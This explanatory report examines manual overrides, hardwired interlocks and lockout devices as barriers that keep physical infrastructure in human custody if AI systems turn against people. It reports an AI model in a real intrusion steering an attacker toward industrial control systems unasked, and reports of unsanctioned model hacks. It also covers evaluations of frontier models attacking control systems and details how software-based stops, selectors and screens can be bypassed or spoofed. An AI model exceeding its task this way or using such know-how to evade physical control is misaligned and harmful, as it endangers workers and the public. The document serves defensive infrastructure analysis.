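# Manual overrides, hardwired interlocks and air gaps as barriers between AI systems and physical infrastructure

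## What a human-only control point is, and what AI systems can already reach

A human-only control point is a device or step that determines whether physical equipment runs, stops or changes state, and that no network command or change to stored software can operate or defeat. A person has to operate it on site. A padlocked breaker, a shutdown circuit built from relays, or a valve with a handwheel and no motor can be a human-only control point. Engineers installed many of these devices for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a pump from starting while someone has an arm inside it.

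Human-only control points matter because an AI system is software. It can act on the physical world by sending commands to equipment that accepts them, or by getting people to act for it. If equipment accepts no commands, an AI system can operate it only through people. People have custody of a facility when they can in practice decide whether it runs and for whom, regardless of who legally owns it. If AI systems one day acted against human interests, the number and placement of human-only control points might affect how long people kept custody.

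### From a control-room screen to a motor

To start a pump at a water works, an operator in the control room clicks "start" on a screen of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to watch and command many machines from a distance. The SCADA server then sends a message over the plant network to a controller, often called a programmable logic controller (PLC). AFCEA, a US association for communications and electronics professionals, describes PLCs as specialized industrial computers that read sensors and use the data to control equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves.

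The controller runs a stored program in a loop, reading its inputs, working through its logic and setting its outputs many times a second. The operator's click changes one value in its memory. On the next pass, the program checks the conditions its programmers wrote in, such as whether the tank has enough water, and switches on an output terminal if they are met.

From that terminal onward, the chain is electrical. A small current flows to the coil of a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. The contactor closes, mains current reaches the motor and the pump turns. Many plants instead use an electronic drive, which can vary the motor's speed. A modern drive contains its own computer, which may take commands directly from the network. A circuit breaker further upstream can cut power to the whole circuit. On larger circuits, a protective relay measures the current and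 trips the breaker when it detects a fault. These relays used to work with coils and moving parts, but new ones are computers. Flow and pressure readings travel the same route in reverse, from sensor to controller to screen.

Engineers call all this equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from information technology (IT) such as office computers. The check on the tank level is an interlock, which prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. In this example the interlock is a line in a program. A float switch that interrupts the current to the contactor's coil would do the same job. Engineers would call that version hardwired because it works through wires and moving parts, without software.

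### A test, and three buttons that look alike

A device is not a human-only control point if any network command, or any change to stored software, could move it or stop it from moving. A breaker that can be closed remotely does not qualify because a command can move it. A stop button that a program can ignore does not qualify either, even though no command can press it. Stored software includes drive settings and relay firmware as well as the controller's program, and a technician can change any of them from a laptop without using a network.

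Suppose the pump's panel carries three red stop buttons of the same size.

Pressing the first button sends a signal to an input of the controller, which changes a value in memory. The program then determines what happens. The original program stops the pump, but an altered one might do nothing, so this button fails the test.

The second button is in series with the power circuit. On a small motor, its contact carries the motor's own current. On a large one, it sits in the wire that feeds the contactor's coil, so pressing it cuts power to the coil and springs pull the contactor open. The pump stops even if the controller's output stays on. This button passes as a means of stopping the pump, with two qualifications. Unless it latches, it holds the pump off only while someone presses it, and the pump restarts on release if the controller's output is still on. The coil version also relies on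 the contactor to open, which may not happen if its contacts have welded together.

The third button forces the power contacts apart through a rigid linkage, as the handle of a disconnect switch does, with no coil in between. The force of the hand can break a light weld between the contacts. If the linkage also latches open and no motor can drive it, the pump stays off until a person comes back to reset the linkage.

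These buttons look the same on the panel, so telling them apart requires the wiring diagram or a test with the controller's output held on. Whether a control point is human-only also depends on the action. Software cannot prevent the second button from stopping the pump, but the controller still has full control over starting it.

### The power to stop and the power to run

That asymmetry is general. The power to stop is the ability to shut equipment down or keep it shut down. The power to run is the ability to keep it working and producing. The pump delivers water only if a whole list of conditions holds at once:

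pump runs = breaker closed AND contactor closed AND valve open AND water in the tank AND ...

The pump stops if any one item is false. A person with sole control of a single item can therefore guarantee that the pump stays off, but would need control of every item to guarantee that it runs. A breaker that can only be closed by hand lets people keep the pump off, but whoever commands the controller, including an adversary, can also stop it by switching off one output.

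The value of a veto depends on the facility. The power to stop equipment may be enough where the danger comes from the equipment running, as it might in a data center that hosts a hostile AI system. That power is of little use at a water works, where the city needs the pumps to keep running. Running them without the normal computers requires staff who know the plant, instruments they can trust, spare parts, and equipment that can still be operated by hand. Ukrainian crews had such equipment after the 2015 blackout, when they closed breakers manually.

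Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food producer. The intruder destroyed the compressors in a refrigeration system by forcing valves into the wrong position, and locked operators out by changing the central controller's credentials. Engineers spent most of a week on repairs. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, so the engineers had to rework the whole system and refill it with gas. A wired stop button, pressed early enough, might have saved the compressors, but it would not have kept the food cold.

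### What AI systems have reached

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated network named "Cooling Tower" to measure part of what AI systems can already reach. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns against drawing strong conclusions from the failure, because the model got stuck in the network's IT sections rather than its industrial part.

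AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model. AISI's other range is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the early version.

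Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. The conditions also favored the attacker, since the simulated networks were small, the model began with access, no defenders responded, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI says its results do not establish how well such capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems. The trend is firmer evidence than any single score. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two newest models it tested afterwards were well above that trend.

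Attackers have also used AI in a real intrusion. In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organizations. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems, to examine the water case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the intrusion from more than 350 artifacts, mostly scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write its tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

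While surveying the office network, Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, a platform that passes data between OT and office systems and offers some control. It classed the gateway as a high-value target and recommended it to the attacker. The attacker had not asked for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude then read the vendor's documentation and directed two rounds of automated password guessing. Both failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

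The password that held is a software barrier, so any equipment the gateway could command would fail the test. Dragos draws limited conclusions from the case. The techniques were public, the models added no new industrial capability, and Dragos does not see autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure in its investigations. The models contributed speed and the knowledge of what the gateway was, which this attacker seems to have lacked.

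Other attackers have targeted the controllers themselves. On 19 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that intruders were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in water, energy and other sectors. The resulting tools can read and write a controller's memory and its stored program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The agencies believe the intruders are mostly doing reconnaissance for later attacks, but write access to the program would let them disable the first of the three buttons.

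Getting a controller to run an attacker's own code, outside its normal program, has proved harder. Researchers at the security firm Forescout successfully used AI to adapt a known attack from one controller to another. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the work needed significant input from the researchers and over $500 in model fees for the final stage, and that an attempt to go further left the controller unusable. The fees would not deter a state, but the need for experts might for a while.

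A lack of expertise about the plant itself has also limited attacks. The security firm Kaspersky counted roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026, and few reached machinery. According to Help Net Security's report on that count, learning which command will wreck a particular plant takes years in the industry, although sending a command to a controller has long been easy. AI models may be supplying some of that knowledge. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, had ten models draw up attack plans against simulated water and power systems, and the best three produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The models used information that Frenos supplied and did not carry out the plans, some of which omitted critical steps or assumed access that the model did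 not have.

In the Frenos study, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, reached only 36.2%. AISI found a much narrower gap in July 2026, with the leading open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on its general cyber tasks. The two evaluations measured different skills, and Frenos did not name its models, so it is hard to say how soon the planning ability will spread.

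People chose the goal in all of these cases, even if not every target along the way. This gives only limited assurance, because AISI has since reported unsanctioned actions by its own AI research system against real people, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. AI systems can also reach plant controls without a break-in. Vendors now build AI into SCADA and other plant control systems to tune production, as Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes, so some operators are themselves installing a model inside the barrier.

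On 6 October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of the most recent and most extensive trial on real equipment. It tested two unnamed frontier models in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run a model got from the network's perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took administrative control of the arm and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own command languages. They had to pause for human approval before each exploit or physical action, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα*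 (2026).

A single SCADA gateway in the laboratory had open, authenticated sessions with fourteen devices, including every controller the model had identified. From there, the model could have sent commands to the controllers while showing false readings on the operators' screens. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on people at the site, because they will use a wired stop button only if something other than the screen gives them a reason to.

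Unlike AISI's ranges, the laboratory had defenses. Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models, but the models often found another route. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting blocked the remote start of a motor. That setting may have been a physical switch that interrupts the start circuit, which no message could bypass, or a value in the drive's memory, which a model could change once it found the right command.

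## Breakers, local switches and locks that are moved by hand

Large circuit breakers have a local/remote selector, a counterpart to the local setting that blocked a remote motor start in Booz Allen's laboratory. Whether the selector stops a network command depends on where it sits in the wiring, and understanding the wiring requires knowing how the breaker works.

### How a breaker opens and closes

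A breaker for several thousand volts or more has to part its contacts within a few hundredths of a second, so most designs store the energy for this in springs. *Circuit Breaker Electrical Components and Operation*, a chapter of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training course, describes the usual arrangement. A motor similar to the one in a hand drill compresses a closing spring, and a latch holds it. Current through the close coil releases that latch, and the spring drives the contacts together and loads the opening springs in the same stroke. A second latch, the trip latch, then holds the breaker closed. Current through the trip coil releases the trip latch, and the opening springs force the contacts apart.

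A closed breaker always holds the energy it needs to open. The motor recharges the closing spring after each closing, which leaves enough stored energy for an opening, a closing and another opening, as Electrical Engineering Portal's *CB Control Schematics* explains. If someone cuts the motor's supply to keep a breaker off, the breaker can still be closed remotely, but only once.

A person can release both latches without electricity by pressing a mechanical button or lever on the front of the breaker. If the motor doesn't work, a worker can charge the spring by hand. One General Electric model has a hexagonal charging stud that takes a 5/8-inch tool, according to the NRC's *GE Magna-Blast Work Shop*.

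Nobody could react to a short circuit in time, so a protective relay energizes the breaker's trip coil automatically. Transformers around the conductors scale the line current down for the relay. With a 300:5 transformer, 180 amps in the line become 3 amps at the relay. In one common type of older relay, a current above the chosen threshold turns a metal disc until a contact completes the trip circuit. In a microprocessor relay, a program compares the measured current with a setting in memory.

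According to the NRC course, the newer relay's outputs can also be used in the closing circuit, for local or remote closing, and engineers can program the relay to operate several breakers automatically. Software can thus control the current to both the trip and closing coils, while the springs, latches and hand-operated buttons remain mechanical. Pressing the trip button opens the breaker regardless of the relay's program, but without another barrier, a remote command can close it again seconds later.

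A person has to switch many small breakers back on at the handle. The 480-volt breakers in a typical motor control panel, for example, trip by themselves on high current but have no close or trip coils, according to the textbook chapter *Circuit Breakers and Disconnects*.

### Where the selector sits in the circuit

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook* (1992) includes a simple circuit breaker control circuit. An operator turns a control switch to "close", which completes a path through a closing relay. A contact on that relay then energizes the closing coil. In a modern substation, a controller's output can replace the operator's switch.

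Engineers can add a local/remote selector to such a circuit in two ways:

```
Selector in series with the coil
(+) -- controller output -- selector (joined only in REMOTE) -- close coil -- (-)

Selector as an input to the controller
(+) -- selector -- controller input
(+) -- controller output -- close coil -- (-)
```

When the selector is wired in series, turning it to LOCAL breaks the path, so no current reaches the coil even if the controller's output stays on.

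In the other version, the selector has the same weakness as the pump's first stop button. Only a line in the controller's program blocks remote closing when the selector is at LOCAL, and an intruder can delete that line. An engineer can tell the two versions apart by setting the selector to LOCAL and forcing the controller's output on, as in the test for the buttons.

Even a series selector blocks only signals on the wires that run through it. Designs often route the protective relay's trip wire around the selector so that the relay can still open the breaker if a fault occurs during local work. With this wiring, an intruder who had reprogrammed a digital relay could open the breaker but not close it. At an unattended substation, the selector normally stands at REMOTE, where it blocks nothing, and somebody has to drive out to turn it.

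### Lockout relays

Re-energizing a transformer after an internal fault could set it on fire, so engineers want a person to inspect it first. They use a lockout relay to keep the transformer disconnected in the meantime. The protective relay energizes the lockout relay's coil, and a spring snaps a rotary switch into the tripped position. Some of the switch's contacts trip every breaker around the transformer, and others open the circuits used to close those breakers. In the traditional design, the switch stays tripped until someone turns its handle back.

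A lockout relay's open contacts block remote closing, as a series selector does. They may not block the mechanical close button on the breaker, so the relay is a weaker barrier against a person on site.

Some lockouts are not human-only control points. A lockout relay may have a reset coil so that the operator doesn't have to go to the substation, and if that coil is connected to a controller, a network command can reset the relay. A digital relay can also imitate the lockout with a value stored in memory, so there is no handle.

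### Visible gaps, padlocks and tags

A breaker's contacts are inside a closed chamber, so a worker checking that it is open sees only a flag or an indicator lamp. A disconnect switch adds a second break in the circuit, often with blades in open air where the gap is visible. It usually cannot interrupt a heavy current, so the breaker has to open first. Many disconnects have only a crank or handle. Others have a motor, and an operator can close those remotely unless the crew uncouples or blocks the drive.

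Indoor switchgear often has no separate disconnect, so workers open a gap between the breaker and the live conductors by winding the whole breaker out of its cabinet, a procedure called racking. Training slides from IEEE (2016), the engineers' professional association, list interlocks that stop anyone from racking a closed breaker and stop the breaker from closing while it is being moved. Fully withdrawing the breaker also unplugs the supply to its motor and coils, so a remote command can't operate it.

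The crew adds a padlock to keep the gap open. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates this step for most of industry in 29 CFR 1910.147, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. Before servicing a machine that could start unexpectedly, workers must shut it down, isolate it, lock the isolating device in the off position, release any stored energy and verify that the machine is de-energized. The lock must identify its owner and be strong enough that removing it takes bolt cutters or similar force. If the device cannot take a lock, the employer may use a warning tag, but OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and can create a false sense of security.

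OSHA defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a manually operated breaker, disconnect switch or line valve. The definition excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. Switching a machine off at its power switch is therefore not enough to isolate its energy, as J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* points out.

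By this definition, even a series selector is not isolation, although it passes the test for a human-only control point. That test concerns commands and software. A worker touching a conductor also needs protection from a damaged control cable that accidentally energizes the close coil, and a selector may not provide it.

The OSHA rule has also helped to spread control points that only people can operate. Since January 1990, US employers who install or substantially renovate a machine have had to fit isolating devices that accept a lock, so that a person can hold the equipment off.

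### Trapped keys

A trapped-key interlock links several devices in a fixed order, and the basic version needs no wiring. Suppose a transformer stands behind a gate, with a breaker and a disconnect upstream:

1. A worker opens the breaker and turns key A in a lock on its frame. The lock's bolt holds the breaker open, and only then can the worker remove the key.
2. Key A unlocks the disconnect. Opening the disconnect traps key A and releases key B.
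3. Key B opens the gate and stays trapped there until the gate is closed again.

To restore power, the worker must follow the steps in reverse. Nobody can close the breaker while the gate is open, because the only key that withdraws the bolt is locked in the disconnect. A remote close command may still energize the coil, but the bolt keeps the contacts apart.

Two variants are weaker. In one, the key turns an electrical contact in the breaker's control circuit, so the lock works as a series selector with a removable handle. In the other, a solenoid releases the key when it receives an electrical signal. If that signal comes from a controller, software can release the key at the wrong moment.

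### Whether software may replace the lock

OSHA has been considering a change for seven years. In a request for information, OSHA (2019) restated that control-circuit devices do not comply with the rule and asked for evidence on their strengths and limitations. The federal regulatory agenda of 3 July 2026 scheduled a proposed rule for November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). In the agenda entry, which SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* reprints, OSHA classes the change as deregulatory and argues that the present rule impedes innovation. Even if OSHA publishes the proposal, the exclusion will stand until it issues a final rule.

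3E's *LOTO 4.0* recounts that a federal appeals court held in 1996 that employers need not use lockout if they can show that automated systems eliminate unexpected startup. In 2024, the voluntary US standard, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, went further and gave alternative methods equal status with lockout. It also added cybersecurity considerations.

The case for change rests largely on how people behave. Melissa Peters, a lawyer who testified before a House subcommittee in May, argued that some lockout procedures encourage workers to take shortcuts when clearing a jam, and that sensors can often make a machine safe faster and more reliably. Adele Abrams, an attorney who has handled hundreds of workplace deaths, also wants an update, but told 3E about a computer-based lockout that went wrong and nearly killed an electrician. After a misunderstanding between two companies, a crew powered down a computer,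 and the equipment he was working on came back on.

Peters may well be right about injuries, since a padlock doesn't protect workers who fail to use it. But a safety controller that protects workers very well against accidents can still accept a new program from an intruder. If employers are allowed to rely on such controllers, some will have less reason to install lockable disconnects, and the agenda entry does not indicate whether OSHA would keep the 1990 design requirement. The entry covers only 1910.147, which does not apply to power lines and substations under a utility's exclusive control.

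### A locked feeder and an intruder in the SCADA system

Suppose a crew is repairing a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to part of a town. The crew has opened the feeder's breaker, turned its series-wired selector to LOCAL, and opened and padlocked a hand-cranked disconnect. A separate OSHA rule for utilities, 29 CFR 1910.269, also requires the employer to ensure that every known source of power to the line is disconnected and tagged, and that workers test for voltage and connect the line to ground. Now suppose an intruder, human or AI, takes full control of SCADA and can also reprogram the controllers and digital relays.

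| Intruder's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Command the breaker to close | The series selector blocks the command. If the selector were only a controller input, the breaker could close, but the disconnect would still keep the line dead. |
| Command the disconnect to close | Nothing moves, because the disconnect has no motor. |
| Delete the tag on the control-room screen | The padlock and the physical tag remain, but operators may think the work is finished. |
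| Close a remote switch that links the far end of the line to a neighboring feeder | Power reaches the line from the other side, unless the crew has disabled that switch too. |
| Open the breakers that supply the substation | The feeder stays dead even after the crew removes its locks. |

The link to the neighboring feeder is the main danger to the crew. The utility rule requires employers to disable such switches and their remote control. If the design does not permit this, a tag is enough, but a tag cannot block a network command. The crew's remaining protection is the ground connection, which turns any returning voltage into a short circuit that protective relays upstream should clear.

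Restoring the feeder takes several steps on site. The employee in charge must confirm that all workers are clear and the grounds are off, report this to the system operator and release the line. Nobody else may release it unless the employer has formally transferred the responsibility. Workers then remove the tags and the padlock and crank the disconnect closed. Finally, they close the breaker with its mechanical button or return the selector to REMOTE so that the control room can close it. The intruder cannot do the work at the disconnect, but might trick people into doing it by forging a message from the control room.

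### Seized mechanisms, spare keys and forgotten jumpers

Hand-operated devices depend on parts that can seize. Degraded lubrication has been the largest contributor to breaker failures in US nuclear plants, according to the NRC course *Circuit Breaker Maintenance*. The oil in greases from the 1960s and 1970s evaporated, and the soap left behind hardened until the bearings stopped moving. The course gives the example of a breaker that should part its contacts in 65 milliseconds but takes 450, and would probably fail during a fault. Synthetic greases last longer, but even a well-greased breaker can slow down if it sits in one position, so the course recommends operating idle breakers at least every 18 months.

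The manual trip lever moves much of the same mechanism as the trip coil, so hardened grease can prevent both from opening the breaker. Devices kept for emergencies are particularly at risk because nobody moves them in normal service.

Poor control of keys is also a weakness, because a key left in a selector or a duplicate of a trapped key lets anyone on site operate equipment out of sequence. Software cannot turn the key, but an AI system could exploit this weakness if a person on site acted for it.

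A bypass can let software commands past the selector. During commissioning, a technician may bridge the selector's contact with a short wire called a jumper so that colleagues can run tests from the control room. If nobody removes the jumper, the selector still turns to LOCAL, but remote commands reach the coil. The jumper may not appear on the wiring diagram, so to find it, someone has to inspect the wiring or repeat the test with the controller's output forced on.

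Even a lock that works perfectly only lets people keep equipment off. A crew cannot lock a typical power breaker closed, because these breakers are trip-free, meaning the contacts open on a trip signal even if someone is holding the close control. Without this feature, a person could hold a breaker closed onto a short circuit. A crew that distrusts a digital relay can disconnect its trip wires and keep the feeder running, but a short circuit would then burn until a breaker further upstream opened. To run the feeder safely, the crew would need another relay that an intruder could not reprogram, such as an old electromechanical one, and someone who knew how to set it.

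## Hardwired protection in power plants

The old electromechanical relay is one of several protective devices that work without software. Power plants also have relief valves, mechanical trips and shutdown circuits that act by themselves when a pressure, speed or voltage passes a limit. Software cannot defeat these devices, though they are not strictly human-only control points because nobody has to operate them. An AI system that controlled every computer in a plant still could not push the equipment past these limits, so people who regained the site might still be able to restart the machinery.

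### How protection works without a program

A spring-loaded relief valve keeps a boiler, tank or pipe from bursting. A spring presses a disc onto an opening while the fluid pushes from the other side. The valve opens when

pressure × disc area > spring force

A spring holds a safety valve shut until the fluid pushes on the valve's disc with more force than the spring does. With a disc of 10 square centimeters and a spring force of 2,000 newtons, the valve opens at 20 bar. Fluid escapes until the pressure drops, and the spring closes the valve again. To raise the opening pressure, someone has to go to the valve and tighten the screw that compresses the spring.

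A turbine needs protection against running too fast. Normally it turns against the electrical load on its generator. If the generator's breaker opens at full power, the load vanishes, and within seconds the steam can accelerate the rotor to a speed that tears it apart. The traditional safeguard, which many owners are now replacing with electronics, is a small bolt set crosswise in the shaft, slightly off center, with a spring holding it in. The force pulling the bolt outward is

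force = mass × distance from the shaft's center × (rotation speed)²

At 110% of the turbine's normal speed, the centrifugal force on the bolt is 1.21 times its normal value, and at about that point it overcomes the spring holding the bolt in. The bolt's tip then strikes a lever, the lever releases the oil pressure that holds the steam valves open, and other springs shut the valves.

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. The magnets' current passes through two trip breakers in series. When either breaker opens, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. Engineers call this a scram or a reactor trip. Each breaker opens when its undervoltage coil loses power, according to an NRC analysis of a 1983 trip. A cut cable or failed power supply therefore shuts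 the reactor down.

Software may still decide when to interrupt the current to that coil. In a plant with digital protection, an intruder who reprogrammed the protection system could prevent an automatic scram, but could not prevent one that operators start through wires that bypass the system.

An intruder can also deliberately trigger any of these devices by raising the pressure or speed. After a successful scram, the reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay in the fuel produces roughly 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. In a reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts, that 0.5% is 15 megawatts of heat. Gravity can stop the chain reaction, but in most reactors operators have to keep pumps running to remove the heat.

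### Manual controls in US reactors

A reactor protection system has several identical channels, so that a single failure cannot disable it. If each of two channels fails independently on 1 demand in 100, both fail on 1 in 10,000. Channels that run the same software are not independent, because they share any programming error and it can make them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

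In July 1993 the NRC's commissioners set its policy on such failures in SRM-SECY-93-087. Designers had to look for faults that could disable a digital safety function and provide another way to perform that function. They also had to give operators displays and manual controls in the main control room that were independent of the digital system and "diverse" from it, meaning that the same fault was unlikely to disable both.

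In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076), Dorman (2022), the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed a revision that would give designers more freedom to argue from risk estimates. It would keep the manual controls for five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, closing the containment building's openings and keeping the building intact. Dorman argued that without separate controls, operators could not perform these functions by hand after a common-cause failure. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted to apply risk estimates to the manual controls too, but the NRC staff considered that impractical.

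The Commission approved the revision with edits in May 2023. The director of reactor regulation circulated the final text in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023). The final text adds a sentence to the staff's draft that lets an applicant propose a different approach to the manual controls if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety."

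Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which reviewers use to check applications, manual controls should connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything the shared fault could affect. Otherwise an operator's signal might have to pass through the failed computer. The plant's owner must also show that operators can act reliably and in time, and must provide procedures and training.

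A second digital system with different software can qualify in place of hardwired controls. The NRC wrote its policy for latent design defects, which are mistakes present in a system from the start, and two separately developed programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But an intruder who reaches both programs can alter both, so diverse software is much weaker protection against an adversary than against accidents. Operators have a control that software cannot defeat only if the designers chose separate wires.

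The policy may change again. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule published that December, cites the 2023 decision as current policy but notes that a separate overhaul of the agency's regulations, which a presidential order started in May 2025, could bring further revisions.

### The UK EPR's backup without computers

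British regulators pushed for a stronger barrier when the French companies EDF and AREVA sought approval for the UK EPR, a large pressurized water reactor. Its protection and control functions relied on two computer platforms. In *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recorded an "absence of adequate C&I architecture" (C&I stands for control and instrumentation). The companies proposed a hardware-based backup that used a different technology, and ONR required the details before it would agree to safety-related construction.

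The backup, the Non-Computerised Safety System, provides protection and control if both computer platforms lose all their functions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It runs on its own platform, UNICORN. EDF Energy's *Sub-chapter 7.7* covers UNICORN's development separately from that of the computer platforms.

ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records that the companies also lowered the reliability they claimed for the computers. High software reliability is hard to prove by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure. If the companies claim less reliability for the computers, something else has to provide the rest.

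Software can undermine such a backup, as two of ONR's other concerns show. Small devices such as sensors may contain their own computers, so ONR asked for a method of justifying these "smart devices". The companies also proposed diverse electronics for processing sensor signals and for the modules that drive the valves and pumps. A backup without computers gives little protection if it depends on a sensor that an intruder can reprogram, or if its command passes through a compromised module.

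ONR concluded in 2013 that the companies' submissions were sufficient, although the detailed design was still to come. ONR's demand was stricter than the US policy, which would accept a diverse digital backup.

### Salem, 1983: the breakers that stayed closed

On 25 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither trip breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. The manual trip worked through the shunt trip, a separate trip coil in the same breakers.

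NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier. Operators had tripped the reactor by hand then too, but did not realize that the automatic trip had failed, although control room indications showed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* recounts that the operators restarted the plant with the fault still present, and that the NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, the agency's largest fine up to then.

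Salem is good evidence that hardwired protection can suffer common-cause failures. The two breakers shared a design and a maintenance program, so the second one added little protection. The manual trip worked because it used a different mechanism, a shunt coil, which engineers later added to the automatic trip.

The case provides less evidence about adversaries, since nobody was trying to keep the breakers closed. The reactor was at low power, so a 30-second delay did no damage, but the same delay at full power could have been far more serious. If the breakers' latches had seized, the manual trip would have failed too, and the operators would have needed another way to cut the current to the rods.

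### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger beam at a target on a turntable, which had to be in position first. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes massive overdoses given to six patients, some of whom died, between June 1985 and January 1987.

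In the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, software mainly made hand-operated machines more convenient. The designers of the Therac-25 put it entirely under software control and removed many of the hardware interlocks, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. Users later found one of the faulty routines in the Therac-20 too, where the hardware interlocks had kept it from injuring anyone. This comparison is the case's best evidence for hardware interlocks, because similar software had very different consequences on machines with more and less hardware protection.

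In 1987 the manufacturer added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safeguard against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Such a circuit doesn't need to identify what has gone wrong in the program, so it should also work against a program that someone has altered on purpose, although the accidents did not test this.

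The Therac-25 accidents do not show that digital protection is generally more dangerous. Leveson and Turner point out that coding errors caused these accidents, whereas most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the software's requirements. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about the software's development remains partial. In *The Therac-25*, her thirty-year retrospective, she observes that software often controls the hardware backups that designers still use. Such a backup would fail against the intruders considered here.

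### Triton, 2017: an attack on the safety system

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts down a process when it becomes dangerous. Most modern SISs use digital logic. In June and August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the SIS controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government has attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute, according to an FBI notice.

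On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia offline. E&E News reported that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) states that attackers had tried to reprogram the safety instrumented system (SIS), which shut the process down safely when a check of its code failed. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware.

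Triton shows that capable attackers can reach a digital SIS and try to change its program. A plant's owner therefore cannot assume that the SIS will still work after an intruder has taken over the ordinary controllers. But the attack caused no explosion, and it did not test relief valves or other mechanical protection. A digital safeguard, the code check, also worked. The attackers had built the malware for one controller model with one firmware version, so the case shows little about how easily they could have repeated the attack elsewhere.

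### What the layers are worth against an adversary

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each layer of protection fails. The example below uses illustrative inputs for a vessel whose pressure can rise dangerously if its control system fails.

| | Random failures | Adversary who controls every digital layer |
|---|---|---|
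| Dangerous rise in pressure | 0.1 per year | 1 per attempt |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mechanical trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accident | 0.000001 per year | 0.01 per attempt |
| Accident without the mechanical trip | 0.0001 per year | 1 per attempt |

If failures are random, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one accident in a million years. The first 0.1 is realistic for an ordinary control system. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, engineers cannot assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 per year, under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems.

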